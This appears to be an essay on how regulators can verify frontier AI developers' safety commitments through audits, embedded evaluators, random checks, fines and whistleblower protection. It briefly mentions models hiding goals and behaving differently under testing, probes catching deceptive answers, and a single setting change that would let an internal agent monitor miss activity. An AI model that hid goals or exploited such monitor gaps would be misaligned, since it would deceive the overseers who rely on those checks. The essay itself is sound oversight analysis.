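Disasters are also rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of a developer's precautions. Suppose one company's safeguards would fail disastrously once in 50 years on average, and another's once in 500 years. The first has an 82 percent chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, and the second has a 98 percent chance. If a company is initially equally likely to be either kind, ten years without a disaster lower the probability that it is the more dangerous kind only from 50 to 45 percent. Small incidents are more frequent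 and would provide more evidence, but California does not require developers to report most incidents in which nobody is hurt.

### What an outsider can test

A safety framework can contain testable statements, but few of them can be about a model's overall danger. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should therefore average at most one such failure every 20 years. The paper concludes that no major framework for regulating AI states an acceptable risk as a number or provides a way to verify one.

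Under one proposed method, an authority sets a maximum failure rate and a range of operating conditions, and a statistical test then estimates whether a system stays below that rate. The method has been demonstrated on an automatic braking system for cars. It suits frontier models less well because it treats failures as random accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks, such as a terrorist searching for wording that gets a model to help with a weapon.

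Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill. They object to using such tests to claim that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so one that conceals a goal can produce the same test results as one that has none.

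Seth and Sankarapu also want outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings. One study they cite used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case. Outside evaluators also seldom get the access that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive.

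This argument is convincing for claims that something is absent. A regulator should treat "our model has no hidden goals" as the developer's opinion, however many tests the model has passed. But much of a framework concerns the developer's conduct, such as which tests it must run before a release, who can overrule the results, and which AI agents it monitors. Records and interviews can confirm or contradict those statements, much as a temperature log can show whether a factory cooked its chicken. The condition that declarations be testable therefore carries over for conduct and specific capabilities, but not for a general assurance of safety. A developer may follow its framework perfectly and still miss a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

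### Random checks inside the company

With only twelve declarers, a regulator can inspect every company instead of a random sample. It should still choose at random what to examine at each one, so that the company cannot prepare only the parts an inspector will see.

Assume that a framework contains 200 commitments, that the developer has broken 10 of them, and that an inspector who examines a broken commitment always recognises it. The inspector draws 20 commitments at random. The first has a 190 in 200 chance of being intact, the next 189 in 199, and so on, so the chance of finding at least one broken commitment is

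1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181) ≈ 66 percent.

A second, independent sample six months later would raise the chance of finding at least one broken commitment to 88 percent if the developer had fixed nothing. But if the inspector recognises only half of the broken commitments in a sample, the chance with a single sample is only 40 percent. If the developer has broken just one commitment, a single sample has a 10 percent chance of including it.

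The last case matters most, because one broken promise about securing a dangerous model may be worse than ten broken promises about holding meetings. An inspector could always check the ten most important commitments and pick another ten at random from the rest. The chance of catching at least one of ten minor breaches would fall from 66 to 43 percent, but the inspector would examine every critical commitment.

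The timing of checks has to change too. A food inspector can test a packet bought from a shop, but checking AI models only after release would miss the period when developers use their most capable models internally. Developers also keep changing the filters, tools and permissions around a model, so a finding can go out of date within weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) therefore recommends that independent evaluators work inside the company continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

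Two early trials show the value of this access and its limits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting would cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider reading Anthropic's framework could not have found this. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

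The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such evaluators. It is harder for a developer to prepare for an evaluator who is always on site than for one who visits once a year, but the developer could still learn which systems the evaluator usually opens, so a regulator should want some checks to be unannounced. Charnock and colleagues list this option but do not include it in their main recommendations.

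### Who audits the developers

The evidence for independent checkers carries over with little change, because AI auditors have the same reason as other auditors to please their clients. Illinois nevertheless lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Its 2026 law is the first in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Annual audits begin in 2028, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

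Those safeguards do not address the conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat, where a lenient auditor could expect more work. The small number of AI developers makes this conflict worse. If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor with 50 factory clients loses 2 percent of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with three AI developers as clients loses a third. Anthropic (2026), itself a developer, warns of "evaluator shopping" in a policy proposal. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators.

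Auditors differ in how much they can see as well as in who pays them. The fullest proposal for AI audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with one system and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
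| 2 | Months of access to several systems, internal records and staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of access to all models, records and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

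Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They say that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that their own cost estimates are very uncertain. Many of these researchers work for AI evaluation organisations, which would gain from compulsory audits.

They argue that audits should be widespread because otherwise a careful developer bears a cost that a careless rival avoids. The earlier evidence supports this, since makers of unhealthy food rarely chose to display their star ratings. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and auditors still reported many false readings. Legally requiring audits does little unless someone also fixes the terms on which auditors work.

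What a favourable audit means depends on its level. At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could catch a mistake like Boeing's but would probably miss a fraud like Enron's. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors be paid by a source other than the developer only from level 3. It would be better to require this from level 1, because a common fund needs no new technology and auditors at the lower levels depend most on the company's word.

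A second team should repeat some of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the American accounting oversight board to inspect the auditors. Qualified people are scarce, so the auditors might be former employees of the developers. Rules on moving between developing and auditing would therefore matter more than they did for audits of smoke and wastewater.

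### Fines that are large enough and fair to the candid

The principle that a lie should cost more than it gains applies to AI developers, but most current penalties fall far short of it. The following example compares the fines with the gain from breaking a promise. It rests on four assumptions:

- The developer earns $20 billion a year, or about $1.67 billion a month.
- Keeping the promise would delay a new model by a month, at a cost of one tenth of that month's revenue, or $167 million.
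- A developer that breaks the promise and hides it has a 10 percent chance of being penalised.
- It would lose no business or reputation.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine | Chance of a penalty needed to match the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, per violation) | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
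| 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million (EU) | $60 million | 28 percent |

The developer would still profit from breaking its promise even if California were certain to impose its fine. The European fine could deter the developer only if the chance of a penalty were nearly three times the 10 percent assumed in the example. At 10 percent, the fine would have to be about 8.3 percent of turnover to deter it.

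The cost of delay is the least certain assumption. If a rival's release meant that a month's delay would cost the developer that month's entire revenue, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be too small a deterrent even if it were sure to be imposed, but it would be more than enough if customers hardly noticed the delay. A fine set as a share of turnover at least grows with the company, and Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with global revenue.

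Large fines can also discourage honesty. Companies that warned investors about weak financial controls later fared worse than those that had wrongly called their controls effective. AI developers have similar reason to be cautious about disclosure, since California's complaint against OpenAI cites what the state describes as the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents.

Leniency can offset this, but only if the full penalty is large. A developer facing a 10 percent chance of a $600 million fine would be willing to confess if confessing cost less than $60 million in total. If the fine were $1 million at the same odds, confessing would have to cost less than $100,000, and legal fees alone might exceed that. A state with small fines can therefore offer almost nothing in return for a confession.

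Aviation regulators do more to encourage candour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidential safety reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, and notes that some aviation reporting systems give limited immunity from enforcement. An AI regulator could likewise reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports a departure from its framework, and impose the heaviest fines for concealing one. Illinois has taken a small step towards this by having auditors describe each material departure and the reason for it.

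### Readers who can stop a release

The public's ability to act on disclosures mostly does not carry over to frontier AI, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on third parties. A company that uses a model to write software has little reason to switch, even if the model might help a stranger make a weapon. Neighbours could use drilling disclosures to oppose a particular well, but an AI disaster could happen anywhere, so no local group has the same reason to oppose a particular model.

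Some readers of a developer's disclosures have power over it, since an insurer can refuse cover and a government department can refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, particularly in health and defence. This would give developers a financial reason to accept audits, but a buyer will care most about faults that affect its own work.

The reader with the most power over a developer would be an official who sees the safety evidence before a model is released and can block the release. Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models, according to Brundage and colleagues. Latham & Watkins reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of new models in the United States. Developers can decline this review, however, and those with the most to hide have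 the strongest reason to do so.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, similar to aviation regulation. Anthropic's proposal would limit this power to catastrophic risks in four areas. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the government agency might have to go to court and could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk. The proposal could also benefit Anthropic commercially if rivals had to adopt costly practices that Anthropic already follows.

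Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports an objection that likens the plan to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Bommasani and colleagues note that seat belts did not make cars unaffordable or stop them from carrying people. These examples rebut the claim that safety rules always ruin an industry, but a month's delay may cost an AI developer much more than a seat belt costs a carmaker.

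By 2026, the FDA had never fined anyone for hiding trial results, although it had the power to. An agency that could block an AI model might be equally reluctant to act, especially if the model were popular or the country were competing with a rival in AI. It would help to make the simplest consequences automatic, such as barring a model's release while a required report is missing. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so officials or embedded evaluators would need access before internal use begins.

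### Protected insiders

Of these conditions, whistleblower protection carries over best. Outsiders cannot observe what happens inside an AI laboratory, so an employee who saw someone skip a test may be the only witness. But Illinois has copied California's rule, which gives special protection only to safety staff. Anthropic's proposal would cover employees in general, as well as contractors.

Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, which might leave a whistleblower unprotected. California and Illinois have fixed this by making large developers' frameworks legally binding.

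Whistleblower rewards also depend on the size of fines. If a state paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of a fine, as the SEC does, an employee would earn at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which may not make up for a lost career. The same share of a $600 million fine would be $60 million to $180 million.

There may also be fewer human witnesses to broken rules. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. When agents do the work, the evidence of a broken rule may be in a log that no employee has read, so reports from insiders cannot replace automatic records and outside access to them.

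### Disclosure first, or audits now

Many people who wanted AI regulation in 2025 thought disclosure should come first because nobody knew enough to write good technical rules. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei's worry that precise compulsory tests would be "too rigid" and soon go out of date. Anthropic (2025) added in its endorsement of SB 53 that a common disclosure requirement would stop competition from pushing developers to disclose less. Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies already had much of the information, so publishing it would cost little and help governments write better rules later.

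The evidence supports part of this case. Disclosure rules reduced pollution from fracking and violations by water suppliers without setting new limits on either. But false reports would not help governments write better rules, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to routinely check reports.

Bommasani and colleagues stated that transparency alone was insufficient, and their motto was "trust but verify". In one of their cases, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Tobacco companies likewise confirmed privately that smoking was harmful and paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In both industries, the companies with the best information also had the strongest reason to misreport it.

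Limited knowledge of the risks is a good reason to postpone a rule on how much risk a model may pose, but not to postpone checks on whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran. An auditor can do those checks without settling any scientific question. Amodei has since concluded that the risks are clear enough to go "beyond transparency", but someone who disagrees with him about the risks could still support audits of what developers say they do.

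### Cost, secrecy and security

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, auditing all twelve developers would cost $12 million a year. Each audit would cost 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 0.2 percent for one earning $500 million. Delay and staff time may cost more than the fee. The shortage of auditors is also serious, because experts who spend months on one company's records cannot test another company's models during that time. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI, and AI researchers may lack experience of auditing.

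Developers have a better case on secrecy. An evaluator working inside a company could learn things that would help a competitor, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting evaluators' access, having them use company computers, and requiring them to wait before joining a rival. Courts already manage similar risks in patent disputes, where the other side's experts read source code on secured computers and may not take copies. But a waiting period makes it harder to recruit evaluators from a small pool.

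When a company withholds parts of a report from the public, an outside reviewer can tell readers whether the omissions matter. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review. Anthropic's policy proposal would require such reviewers to say whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

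Giving evaluators access to a model creates a real security risk, because a thief who stole the model could remove its safeguards. But this is mainly a reason to be careful about where evaluators work. Remote access sends passwords and data over the internet, while an evaluator in a locked room at the company can see more with less risk of a leak. Security concerns also don't justify keeping everything secret. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish a general description of a risk, which a company can usually publish, from the details of a specific weakness, which it should first give to those who can fix it.

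Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an AI evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, but also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Regulators should reject that option, because it would recreate the loophole that lets food companies stop an FDA review when the agency asks difficult questions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest letting developers correct factual errors and publish a reply, which protects them without letting them suppress unfavorable findings.

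### A checklist for one declaration

A reader can ask the same few questions about any statement in a safety framework. Take, for example, this one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted by Charnock and colleagues: "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models."

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's sentence |
|---|---|
| What could an outsider observe that would prove it false? | Almost nothing. OpenAI could release a model without an outside evaluation and say that none was feasible. |
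| Does it say what will happen, to which models and by when? | No. It names no model, danger, test or deadline. |
| Who can check it, and with what access? | The sentence names nobody. California's transparency reports must describe the role of outside evaluators, so a reader can at least see whether there were any. |
| Who chooses and pays the checker, and who controls the report? | It does not say, so OpenAI could decide all of this. |
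| Does the check come before the danger? | It does not say. An evaluation at release would miss the risks of internal use. |
| What would breaking it cost, compared with keeping it? | Up to $1 million in California, if the state could prove a breach of such a flexible promise. Keeping it might delay a release. |
| Which reader could act on a breach? | California's attorney general or the European AI Office. Most customers would have little reason to. |
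| Could an employee report a breach safely and specifically? | Some staff have legal protection, but the wording gives them little to report. |

In the sentence, OpenAI says it is willing to use outside evaluators, but not that any particular model will have one. Charnock and colleagues quote similar passages in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate".

A more testable version might read: "Before our staff use any model that reaches our high-risk threshold for cyberattacks, an evaluator appointed by the regulator will test it for at least ten working days. The evaluator will publish its findings no later than the day we release the model." An employee could then report that staff had started using the model too early, and anyone could see on release day if the findings were missing.
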